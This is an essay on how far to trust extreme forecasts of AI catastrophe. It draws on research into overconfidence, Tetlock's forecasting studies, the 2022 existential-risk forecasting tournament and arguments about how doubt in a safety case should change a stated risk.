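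Another explanation is that confident people work from a small sample. Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Patrik Hansson proposed that people setting a range think of a few possible answers and use the spread of those answers. *The samplr package*, a recent toolkit for simulating human judgement, uses this account. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who thinks of five values, orders them, and uses the second and fourth as the limits of a 60% range.

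That range is too narrow. Five numbers leave six gaps, counting the regions below the lowest and above the highest, and a sixth number drawn in the same way is equally likely to land in any of them. Only two gaps lie between the second and fourth numbers, so the "60%" range will contain the sixth number only a third of the time. Using the lowest and highest of the five as limits raises this to two thirds. To reach 90%, the person would have to think of 19 values and use the lowest and highest. She reads her sample honestly but is still overprecise because it is too small.

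The same limit applies to imagined futures. Someone who pictures ten ways AI development could go, and sees disaster in all of them, might sincerely report a 100% chance of disaster. But ten cases are too few to support even a claim of 99.9%, and futures imagined by one person are unlikely to be a fair sample of what might happen.

### Why the form of the question matters

Tests of overconfidence give quite different results, which suggests that people are not simply too confident in general. In *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, Moore and Schatz (2020) showed 446 people photographs of strangers and asked them to guess each stranger's weight. On average, participants put the chance that they were within ten pounds at 66%, but they were that close only 36% of the time. In a second experiment, 115 people gave ranges that were meant to have a 50% chance of containing the right answer,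 both for weights and for numbers drawn from a bingo cage. These ranges were too wide, containing the true weight 69% of the time and the bingo number 66% of the time.

Moore and Schatz mention an earlier finding that may explain this: people make their 50% ranges about as wide as their 98% ranges. They seem to settle on a width that feels reasonable and barely change it when asked for more certainty. The same range can be too wide for a 50% claim and far too narrow for a 98% one. In the experiments with odds, accuracy also rose much less than the certainty people claimed. A listener therefore has more reason to distrust a source's claim of 99.9% than the same source's claim of 70%.

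Dorst and Mandelkern read the range tests more charitably in *The case for overconfidence is overstated*. They think people who give a range are trying to be informative as well as accurate. If a friend asks for the population of the United Kingdom, "between one million and a billion" is safe but useless, and most people would rather give a narrower range and risk being wrong. As evidence, they note that people almost never give ranges that are too wide in these tests, but are often underconfident on easy questions when asked to state their confidence.

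It is also hard to pay people to give honest ranges. Dorst and Mandelkern consider rewarding participants for getting exactly nine out of ten ranges right. A participant's best strategy would then be to give nine ranges from zero to infinity and one that is certainly wrong. Their argument weakens the evidence from ranges, including some of the most dramatic figures. It does much less to explain why people who gave odds of a million to 1 that they had chosen the right cause of death were so often wrong, because they only had to say how likely their chosen answer was to be right.

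### Trick questions and noise

Critics of the stated-confidence tests have focused on how researchers choose the questions. When asked whether Rome or New York is farther north, many people say New York, because its winters are colder and colder cities are usually farther north, but the answer is Rome. A quiz full of such questions will make sensible people look overconfident, because they are relying on clues that normally work. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argued in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that overconfidence can appear, disappear or reverse depending on how the researcher picks the questions.

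Winman, Juslin and colleagues (2014) report in *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* that overconfidence often shrinks or vanishes when researchers draw questions at random from a natural environment. They tested 213 people from Uppsala on questions chosen to be representative, and found that those who were good with numbers were not overconfident on average. AI researchers are good with numbers, so this is a point in their favour. But an average over all levels of confidence can hide errors in the answers people were most sure of, and the questions were about a world the participants already knew.

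Whether AI will cause a catastrophe may well be a trick question in this sense. Dismissers can point out that people have often predicted disaster from a new technology and have usually been wrong, and alarmists that humans have driven many less intelligent species to extinction. Each clue works in familiar cases, but nobody knows which, if either, will work for machines more intelligent than we are.

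Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu raised a statistical objection in 1994. If people judge their own performance imperfectly, they will tend to underestimate very good results and overestimate very bad ones. The pattern appears in Moore and Healy's own experiment, in which students took ten-question quizzes and then estimated their scores. On the easy quizzes, they averaged 8.86 correct answers and estimated 8.64. On the hard ones, they averaged 0.71 and estimated 1.50. This can happen without vanity, because a score near zero leaves more room to overestimate than to underestimate.

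Random noise in people's stated confidence can also make them look overconfident when they say they are certain. Suppose a woman gets 80% of a long quiz right, and her stated confidence varies at random between 60% and 100%, averaging 80%. Her confidence matches her accuracy overall, but she is right 80% of the time both when she says she is certain and when she says she is 60% sure. A researcher who looked only at the certain answers would call her overconfident, and one who looked only at the 60% answers would call her underconfident.

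This defends the woman well against the charge of bias, but it doesn't help anyone who has to rely on her "certain" answers, since one in five is wrong whatever the cause. The problem is worse for someone following the AI debate in the news, because journalists and list-makers pick out the highest and lowest figures. Some of those figures, low as well as high, will be extreme because the person who gave them happened to err in that direction.

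Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, argues that calibration scores are a great guide to how wrong someone's past judgements were but a flawed guide to how rational they were. A careful person with misleading evidence can score badly. Even if most near-certain forecasts about AI turn out to be mistaken, the people who made them may have reasoned well, so a listener could reject their probabilities and still respect their reasoning.

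### People who find out quickly

Plous lists expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and National Weather Service forecasters as people who show little or no overconfidence. All of them regularly learn whether their judgements were right. Even when weather forecasters give very high or very low chances of rain, those chances match how often it rains fairly well. A forecaster who says 99% when she should say 90% will, within months, see ten times as many misses as she expected.

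Even good feedback may only partly correct overconfidence. Mannes and Moore told some participants how far off each temperature guess was, and they were still too sure of their accuracy, though less so than people who got no feedback. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors* reports that the bias went away only when the researchers made the errors look 2.5 times as large as they were.

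Experience without feedback can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Prims and Moore give the example of police officers, who become more confident over their careers that they can spot lies, although they seldom learn whether they were right. A trial verdict may come years later and may provide little evidence of who lied during the arrest. In Prims and Moore's own studies, older people had more precise beliefs than younger people but did not perform better. The correlation between age and precision was weak, though, and did not appear when the researchers asked for ranges.

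AI researchers quickly learn whether a program runs or a new training method improves a model, but they get no such feedback on whether superintelligence causes human extinction. Their successes may justify confidence about the next model, but don't show whether 99% confidence about human extinction is well calibrated. Harms attributes Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence to decades of thinking about the danger. Although this may have taught them a great deal about AI, it hasn't shown them how often they are wrong when they feel this sure about its consequences.

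### What carries over to AI

Applying a laboratory error rate to p(doom) would be a mistake. People who gave enormous odds in Fischhoff's experiment were right 85% to 90% of the time. If that rate applied to both Yampolskiy and LeCun, the chance of catastrophe would be at least 85% by Yampolskiy's forecast and the chance of no catastrophe would be at least 85% by LeCun's, which is impossible. The rate came from two-choice questions, where a blind guess is right half the time, and it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe was to begin with.

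The weak connection between extra certainty and extra accuracy is more likely to carry over, because it appears across different questions and kinds of people. If quiz-takers' real odds of being right barely tripled while their stated odds rose ten-thousandfold, there is little reason to think that Yampolskiy's extra nines, or LeCun's zeros, reflect the evidence any better. Someone who says 99.9% may have somewhat better reasons than someone who says 95%, but probably not the fifty times stronger evidence that the difference in odds implies.

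One recent method can detect overconfidence before the outcome is known. *Deliberation in Guesstimation* compared people's answers with one another instead of with the truth. It estimated the error that participants shared and set it aside. The remaining variation was much larger than the uncertainty people had reported about their own answers, so as a group they must have been too sure. The experiment dealt with estimates of quantities, and the method doesn't apply directly to the probability of a single event. But the disagreement about AI raises a similar suspicion. Researchers who have read much of the same work put the probability of doom anywhere from almost 0% to almost 100%, so at least one of the near-certain groups will turn out to be wrong.

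We can't tell from the disagreement which camp that is, and one of them may have seen something the other has missed. Quizzes about tigers and causes of death also can't show how well specialists forecast events in their own field. The political experts whose predictions Philip Tetlock collected over two decades are a closer comparison, because they were forecasting real events and many were very sure.

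## Hedgehogs, foxes and the forecasting record, including on AI

Tetlock, a psychologist, began collecting forecasts in the 1980s and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. His participants worked in fields such as political science, economics and journalism. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, his later book with Dan Gardner, 284 experts made 82,361 predictions. About 15% of the events the experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they called sure did not.

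According to *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's summary of the book, each question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing power at the next election, keeping its position or strengthening it, and the expert divided ten points among them. The scale had no finer steps, so someone who was 97% sure of an outcome had to give it all ten points, and a few "sure things" were bound to fail. Rounding could explain a failure rate of up to about 5%, but not 27%. The 15% figure is harder to judge. If "little or no chance" covered outcomes that got one point out of ten, the experts expected some of those to happen, and 15% isn't far from what they expected.

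The format made ruling outcomes out easier than predicting them, which makes the experts look better at it. If the three possible outcomes were equally common, one picked at random would happen 33% of the time and fail to happen 67% of the time. Outcomes the experts called sure happened 73% of the time, and outcomes they ruled out failed to happen 85% of the time. On that assumption, a "sure thing" was evidence for an outcome with a Bayes factor of about 5.4, and a "no chance" was evidence against it with a factor of about 2.8. If near-certain statements about AI were as informative, a listener who put the chance of doom at 10% would go up to about 38% after hearing an alarmist, or down to about 4% after hearing a dismisser. Both are real changes, but neither brings the listener near the probability the source stated.

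According to Collins, Tetlock's experts did better than Berkeley undergraduates, but barely better than someone who always gave each of the three outcomes a one-third probability. Newspapers turned this into the claim that experts are no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject that reading in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They say the experts struggled to outperform simple extrapolation and specialists from other fields, which is a less dramatic failure.

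### Who did worst

Tetlock scored each expert on calibration and on discrimination, the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. A forecaster who always says "one third" may be perfectly calibrated and still useless. Discrimination rewards extreme probabilities when they are right, so the scoring was not biased against confident people.

Forecasters' accuracy depended on their style of thinking, which Tetlock measured with a questionnaire, and not on their years of experience or whether they worked in the field the question was about. In the terms he took from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many small things, distrust grand theories and combine information that may conflict. Foxes did better on both scores. In Tetlock's book, the worst forecasters were hedgehogs with extreme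 views who made long-range predictions about their own speciality. One likely reason is that a specialist has more material to defend a favourite theory with.

Collins reports that after a surprising outcome, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that Bayes' theorem required, given the odds they had stated beforehand, and hedgehogs by about 19%. If an expert should have dropped from 80% to 40%, a typical fox would have stopped at about 56% and a typical hedgehog at about 72%. In some exercises, hedgehogs moved the wrong way. Many experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had, though foxes did this less than hedgehogs.

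Hedgehogs often state extreme probabilities, but not all do, and not everyone who states one is a hedgehog. Yampolskiy argues like a hedgehog when he compares controlling superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine, because he treats a single principle as settling the matter. So does someone who dismisses AI risk because people have always panicked about new technology. Such arguments can be right. Physicists rule out perpetual motion using one theory, and they don't need a wider range of perspectives to do so. But Tetlock's result means that, in politics, experts who relied on one theory usually had a worse theory than they thought.

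### What the Good Judgment Project added

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to compete in forecasting tournaments. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers' team, the Good Judgment Project, won every year. It collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 questions, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. Each year the team picked out the most accurate 2% of its volunteers, whom it called superforecasters. They remained accurate in later years, so luck doesn't explain their success.

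In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report that the better forecasters had more political knowledge and higher intelligence scores, enjoyed hard problems, and did well on a test of "actively open-minded thinking", which measures whether people look for information that contradicts their beliefs. The behaviour that best predicted accuracy was how often they updated their forecasts.

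The list does not include the questionnaire that separated foxes from hedgehogs. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes open-mindedness as "close to this notion of being more foxlike", so the project supports his earlier finding only indirectly. The project's volunteers also differed from the professionals in the first study, since few had built a career on a theory that a wrong forecast would cast doubt on.

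Frequent updating is hard to use as a test of near-certain sources. Yampolskiy's steadiness would be a bad sign in someone whose estimate was 60%, but someone who was right to be at 99.9% would seldom see evidence that justified a large change. Asking such a source what evidence would change their estimate, and by how much, is more informative.

Tetlock gives an example of strong opinions distorting forecasts. One question asked whether French or Swiss investigators would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some forecasters instead answered the question of whether Israel had killed him. They were sure it had not, so they said no. The best superforecasters listed other ways polonium might have got into his body and put the probability above one half. The investigators did find polonium, though this did not prove that Israel had killed him.

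Precise numbers from people like the superforecasters can be meaningful. Rounding their forecasts to the nearest 10% made them measurably less accurate, according to Mellers and colleagues. But the superforecasters had tested records and were answering questions that would soon be settled. Nobody has shown that any forecaster can distinguish 99.9% from 99.999999% on a question about the next century.

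### Why pushing an average towards the extremes can help

The Good Judgment Project improved its forecasts by making them more extreme, a method known as extremizing, which might seem to vindicate people who give extreme numbers. The team converted everyone's probabilities to odds, took the geometric mean, and raised it to a power estimated from earlier questions. With a power of 2, for example, average odds of 3 to 1 (75%) become 9 to 1 (90%).

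Extremizing works because people know different things. Suppose two detectives both start at even odds that a suspect is guilty. Each finds a separate clue that is three times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent, so each says 75%, and their average is also 75%. Someone who knew both clues would put the odds at 9 to 1, or 90%. If the detectives had found the same clue, 75% would be correct and extremizing would be a mistake. According to Tetlock, the more diverse the information behind the forecasts, the more extremizing is justified. It did little for the superforecasters, who had already shared what they knew.

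This is no reason for a single detective to say 90%, because her 75% already reflects everything she knows. Mellers and colleagues write that individuals are often overconfident, while the average of many forecasts may be less confident than the group's combined knowledge justifies.

Yampolskiy adds nines to his probability of doom because other people have their own grounds for expecting it, which is an extremizing argument. If their grounds are independent of his, they should make him more confident. But he would also have to count the people who have independent grounds for expecting no catastrophe, and because he is famous for predicting doom, he probably hears disproportionately from people who agree with him.

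Pooling near-certain numbers can also produce absurd results. The geometric mean of the odds implied by Yampolskiy's 99.9% and LeCun's 0.01% corresponds to a probability of about 24%. Replacing the 99.9% with Yampolskiy's other figure, 99.999999%, raises the result to 99%. Someone combining forecasts this way would first need to limit the influence of the extreme ones.

### Forecasts made a quarter of a century ahead

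Questions about AI catastrophe cover decades, and few studies have followed forecasts for that long. Tetlock and colleagues found one set of long-range forecasts in the files of the original project. Tetlock had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, including secessions. By 2022 the researchers could score all the answers. The table gives the average probabilities for the 25-year questions.

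| Who was forecasting | Countries that went nuclear | Countries that did not | Borders that changed | Borders that did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in that subject | 72% | 9% | 37% | 14% |
| Everyone else | 52% | 13% | 41% | 14% |

The nuclear specialists did clearly better than the non-specialists and raised fewer false alarms, although the researchers had suspected that they would exaggerate the danger because it makes their work look important. When specialists put the chance of a country acquiring nuclear weapons above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for non-specialists. Expertise brought no advantage on questions about borders. Tetlock and colleagues warn that the samples were small, the participants were hurried, and the questions were chosen to give forecasters a fair chance. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed nuclear status.

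The nuclear result gives some reason not to distrust AI safety researchers just because they have a professional interest in doom, though the border result gives some reason not to defer to them either. Nuclear specialists knew what a weapons programme looks like in its early stages because they had seen several. AI specialists cannot have learned the early signs of a catastrophe in the same way.

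About 65% of the answers were exactly zero. Participants had to choose between 0 and 10%, and the researchers told them to round down if they were nearer to zero. Most of these zeros were correct, because most countries don't acquire nuclear weapons or lose territory. Being nearly sure that a rare event won't happen is often good forecasting.

A rare disaster can reverse the ranking of forecasters. The 1997 group also estimated the risk of nuclear war in the next ten years. Specialists gave an average of 5% and non-specialists 13%, and since there was no war, the specialists scored better. The researchers then recalculated the scores as if war had broken out in that period. The ranking reversed, with an average logarithmic penalty of 3.21 for the specialists and 2.63 for the non-specialists. They conclude that top forecasters will always lose their lead after a sudden catastrophe if they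 took the risk less seriously than other people did.

The same applies to people who dismiss the risk. Each year without an AI catastrophe improves their record, but only slightly. If one person puts the risk of catastrophe over a decade at 10% and another puts it near zero, a decade without one favours the second person by a factor of only about 1.1.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The main participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. They forecast alone at first and then in teams, from June to October 2022, and the organisers paid them for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. ChatGPT came out a month after the forecasts closed, so the numbers record what people thought before most of the public had used a chatbot. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives these medians:

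| Event caused by AI | By | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Human extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Death of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

"Extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The extinction figures therefore leave out a permanent loss of control that more people survive, so they should be lower than the same people's p(doom).

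The median superforecaster was therefore near-certain that AI would not cause extinction this century. Superforecasters are selected for accuracy, and many have the habits of foxes, so distrusting every near-certain source would mean distrusting proven forecasters as well as a quarter of AI researchers. Their median of 0.38%, or odds of about 260 to 1 against, was still much less extreme than LeCun's limit, which means odds nearly forty times longer, although LeCun's figure covers more than extinction if he meant catastrophe in general.

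Neither group was a neutral sample. Readers discussing Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* point out that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Only about 30 experts answered the AI questions.

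Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views, although both had money to gain by persuading people. The discussions may have been poor. Participants commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten recalled that only about a third of one team joined in, and that some of those worried about AI had a superficial knowledge of machine learning. Others thought the superforecasters had not understood the arguments. These are a few people's memories, but they make the failure to agree less surprising.

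### How the AI forecasts turned out

By 2025 the organisers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and AI had progressed faster than either group expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* includes results for three tests of language models and for the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

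| Question | Superforecasters' probability for what happened | Experts' probability for what happened |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were wrong in the same direction, but the superforecasters were further off. The strength of this evidence for the experts' view of AI depends on how closely the outcomes of the four questions were linked. If they were independent, the results would be about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If one cause, such as unexpectedly fast progress in language models, decided all four, the factor could be as low as 4. It is probably nearer to 4, because the same kind of system did well on all four questions.

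Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So the superforecasters did not expect too little change on every subject. In both groups, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. But assuming little change worked badly for AI.

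Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI, at least in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems' predictions with those superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes an institute survey on when AI would beat the superforecasters on this benchmark. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. The institute has since announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that AI has probably drawn level already, at least a year before the superforecasters' median date for AI to pull ahead.

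Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It says AI systems have not matched superforecasters in its work for clients, and notes that professional forecasters have led the AI systems in every quarterly contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but a live contest is a stronger test than a comparison with human forecasts from 2024.

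Some forecasts of AI progress have been good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecast about right on two difficult benchmarks, one for research engineering and one for mathematics, and fairly close on two others. But on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, the median was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI suggests that some forecasters had not extrapolated the existing trend. The errors have mostly been in one direction, but they have not always been large.

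### Whether the low extinction numbers were overconfident

The superforecasters gave AI progress too little probability, so their 0.38% for extinction may also be too low. A survey after the tournament helps to show by how much. In it, some participants estimated the risk again on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, would exist by 2070. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among the experts.

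So even a superforecaster who had been certain of rapid progress would have given about 1%. Underestimating the speed of AI progress can explain a fourfold error, but not the gap between superforecasters and alarmists. They disagree about how dangerous such a system would be, and the benchmark results contain almost no information about that.

The error might be larger for two reasons. First, general AI that arrived in 2030 would have seventy years to cause extinction before 2100, whereas the question allowed for an arrival as late as 2070. When the survey extended the period to 2200, the superforecasters' median tripled to 3%. Second, people who misjudged AI's progress because they had a mistaken picture of AI may have relied on the same picture when they judged its dangers. This second reason supports more doubt about their estimates, but not specifically a higher estimate, and it also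 applies to alarmists whose picture of AI proved wrong.

The most extreme figure is the 0.0001% for 2030, which means odds of about a million to 1 against extinction within eight years. The superforecasters also gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that general AI existed. Medians from different questions don't combine exactly, but these two imply that such an AI, if it existed, would have at most about one chance in 10,000 of destroying humanity by then. If someone now raised the 1% to 50% and kept the one in 10,000, the risk would be fifty times higher but still only 0.005%. The superforecasters could therefore have been badly wrong about the technology and nearly right about extinction in the short run, since killing everyone in a few years is difficult. If humanity survives until 2030, though, nobody will know from that whether the correct number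 was 0.0001%, the experts' 0.02% or something higher.

### Whether short-term accuracy says anything about p(doom)

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 settled questions and any of the long-term risk estimates. The organisers had hoped that people who were accurate about the near future would lean one way on the distant future, so that others could follow them. The lack of correlation may be partly because nearly everyone in the tournament was a fairly good forecaster, far better than members of the public, and differences within a skilled group are harder to detect. Only a few of the settled questions were about AI.

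Forecasting records from elsewhere are also inconclusive. One reader of the institute's announcement noticed that several forecasters with strong results in a 2023 contest, including the Metaculus community and a group called Samotsvety, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. Hadshar lists Metaculus at 1.9% for extinction by 2100, five times the superforecasters' median. The reader acknowledged that the sample is tiny, but these estimates make it hard to claim that good forecasters as a group have rejected the danger.

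Because the organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay the winners, they rewarded people on the long-range questions for predicting what other participants would say. The best fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave extinction from AI by 2100 a median probability of 0.088%, and the best fifth of AI experts gave it 0.24%, both well below the medians of their groups. Hadshar thinks this could justify giving more weight to low estimates, if people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting events. But the best fifth of AI experts was only five people, and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, which may only mean that they knew one another well. The measure also can't identify someone who is right when most others are wrong, and both Yampolskiy and LeCun are far from the typical answer.

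Karger and colleagues did find that the participants most worried about AI differed from the rest. Their long-range forecasts were particularly extreme, though their short-range forecasts were not, and they overestimated how worried other people were. The researchers think people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of being embarrassed soon. That would be a reason to discount an extreme forecast about the distant future, even from someone whose forecasts for next year are sensible. Another possible explanation is that these participants believe AI will be safe until it becomes superintelligent and deadly afterwards, in which case they should make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for the century.

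## From the probability inside an argument to the probability to believe

A p(doom) of 99.9% or 0.01% is the probability that follows if the argument behind it is right. A listener also has to allow for the chance that the argument is wrong.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

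P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

An expert's calculation gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The listener still has to estimate P(A), the probability that the argument is sound, and the fallback, P(X | not A), which is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

Ord and colleagues imagine a safety report that puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does. In the formula, the case where the report is sound contributes about one in a billion and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a million. The reader should therefore put the risk at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of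 a flaw.

The formula also covers arguments that catastrophe is impossible. A person can accept such an argument and still obey Cromwell's rule by leaving some chance that it is flawed.

### The collider safety arguments

Ord and colleagues tested their formula on particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven would create "strangelets", clumps of a hypothetical kind of matter that might convert the whole planet into more of itself. In 1999 the physicist Arnon Dar and colleagues argued that similar collisions already happen in nature, when cosmic rays collide in open space. Any dangerous strangelets made this way would end up inside newly forming stars and blow them up. Since astronomers know roughly how often stars explode, Dar's group could calculate that the danger was less than two in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

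Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, which is 1.5 million times the risk they calculated.

In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in its safety case. Physicists had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived. Ord and colleagues rightly take this as proof that experts can miss an important flaw. But when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected it, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, a lower limit than the original one. Whether a flaw in a safety argument should make anyone more afraid depends on what there is to believe without the argument.

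The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva raised a similar fear about black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. The chance that somebody had made a mistake was vastly greater than that, so the number meant only that the risk was negligible if the physicists were right.

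In print, Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three arguments but no probability. Each argument was meant to hold if the ones before it failed. Tiny black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays without being harmed. If they were stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than it will last anyway, or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a one in a hundred chance of being flawed, and the flaws were unrelated, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million.

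Ord and colleagues were still not satisfied. They supposed that society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 deaths on average, and that only one such safety argument in 10,000 is flawed. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the risk would be acceptable only if the chance of disaster given a flawed argument were below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had given good reasons for a figure that low. The collider has since run for years without harm, but this hardly counts against them, because they also thought a disaster was very unlikely.

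Flawed arguments are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals examined them as closely as the leading ones do. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. A mistake can also lie in the model or in the theory behind it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody in his day knew that radioactive decay heats it from within. Most arguments about superintelligence involve little calculation, so the main worry is a mistake in the underlying theory, like Kelvin's.

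### An election model and a lottery ticket

The blogger Scott Alexander made the same point in 2010 with an election. In his example, a statistical model gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning, and you know nothing else about the race. That much confidence isn't justified, because a programmer may have made a mistake, or someone may have swapped the candidates when publishing the result. If there is one chance in a hundred that the model is worthless, and you would otherwise call the race even, the incumbent's chance is about 99.5%, which is odds of about 199 to 1 instead of almost a billion to 1.

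The correction still applies even though a mistake could also have made the model's number too low, because a probability of 999,999,999 in a billion has almost no room to rise. The model was also your only reason for moving away from 50%, so the less you trust it, the closer to 50% your own probability should be.

In a lottery with a billion tickets, by contrast, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion, and nobody needs to raise it in case they are wrong about how the lottery works. If someone has rigged the draw, they are no more likely to have rigged it for Bob than for anyone else, so his chance is still one in a billion.

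Much of the dispute about dismissers depends on whether AI catastrophe is more like the election or the lottery. A tiny probability such as 0.01% is a sensible starting point if catastrophe is like Bob's lottery ticket, but if it is like the election, that figure comes from an argument, and doubts about the argument should raise it.

### What doubt does to 99% and to 0.01%

Suppose a listener gives each side's argument an 80% chance of being sound. The table shows the probability they should assign after hearing one source, depending on the probability they would assign if its argument were unsound.

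| Fallback | Source says 99% | Source says 99.999999% | Source says 0.01% | Source says 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.4% | 80.2% | 0.21% | 0.20% |
| 10% | 81.2% | 82.0% | 2.01% | 2.00% |
| 30% | 85.2% | 86.0% | 6.01% | 6.00% |
| 50% | 89.2% | 90.0% | 10.01% | 10.00% |

The extra nines in an estimate hardly change what a listener should believe. Yampolskiy's 99.999999% moves the listener less than one percentage point further than 99% would, and Andreessen's zero has practically the same effect as LeCun's 0.01%. The fallback matters a great deal, particularly for sources who dismiss the risk. After hearing LeCun, a listener with a fallback of 1% should put the probability of doom at 0.2%, while one with a fallback of 30% should put it at 6%, nearly thirty times as high.

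Doubt can greatly multiply a tiny probability, whether that is the chance of catastrophe or the chance of avoiding one. With a fallback of 30%, it multiplies LeCun's number by 600. It takes only about a seventh off an alarmist's 99%, but an estimate of 99.9% leaves a 0.1% chance of no catastrophe, and the same doubt raises that chance to 14%, or 140 times as much. Ord and colleagues acknowledge this symmetry, though they explain that their formula is most useful for tiny risks, since an adjustment that doubles a risk of 0.001% would move one of 10% only to 10.001%.

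The practical effects differ. A rise from 0.01% to 6% turns a danger that most governments would ignore into one of the largest they face, whereas a fall from 99% to 85% still leaves an emergency. The alarmist might choose a different remedy, though, because someone who gives humanity one chance in seven has more reason to work on imperfect safety methods than someone who gives it one in a thousand.

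A source may reply that the number already includes these doubts, and Yampolskiy does allow for a mistake. But with a fallback of 30%, his 99.9% implies at most a one in 700 chance that his argument is flawed, and his 99.999999% implies at most one in 70 million. LeCun's 0.01% implies at most one in 3,000. Only an unusual kind of argument would deserve that much trust. For comparison, the retraction estimate for biomedical papers was between one in 1,000 and one in 100, even though those papers were based on data.

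With a fallback of 1%, LeCun's argument could have a 1% chance of being flawed. Someone with that fallback would count as a dismisser before hearing any argument. An alarmist would have to start from 99% to be in the same position, which would be much harder to defend.

### Choosing the fallback

The probability someone assigns out of ignorance depends on how they divide the question. Someone who knows nothing about whether a catastrophe will happen might choose 50%, so as to favour neither answer. But if the catastrophe requires four safeguards to fail, someone equally ignorant about each might give each a 50% chance of failing, multiply, and get about 6%.

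Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines a layered model of this kind by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne. He argues that, because of how the layers are related, someone who is indifferent should give doom a higher probability than they might at first. This is plausible if one failure makes the next more likely, because four safeguards that tend to fail together protect people less well than four independent ones.

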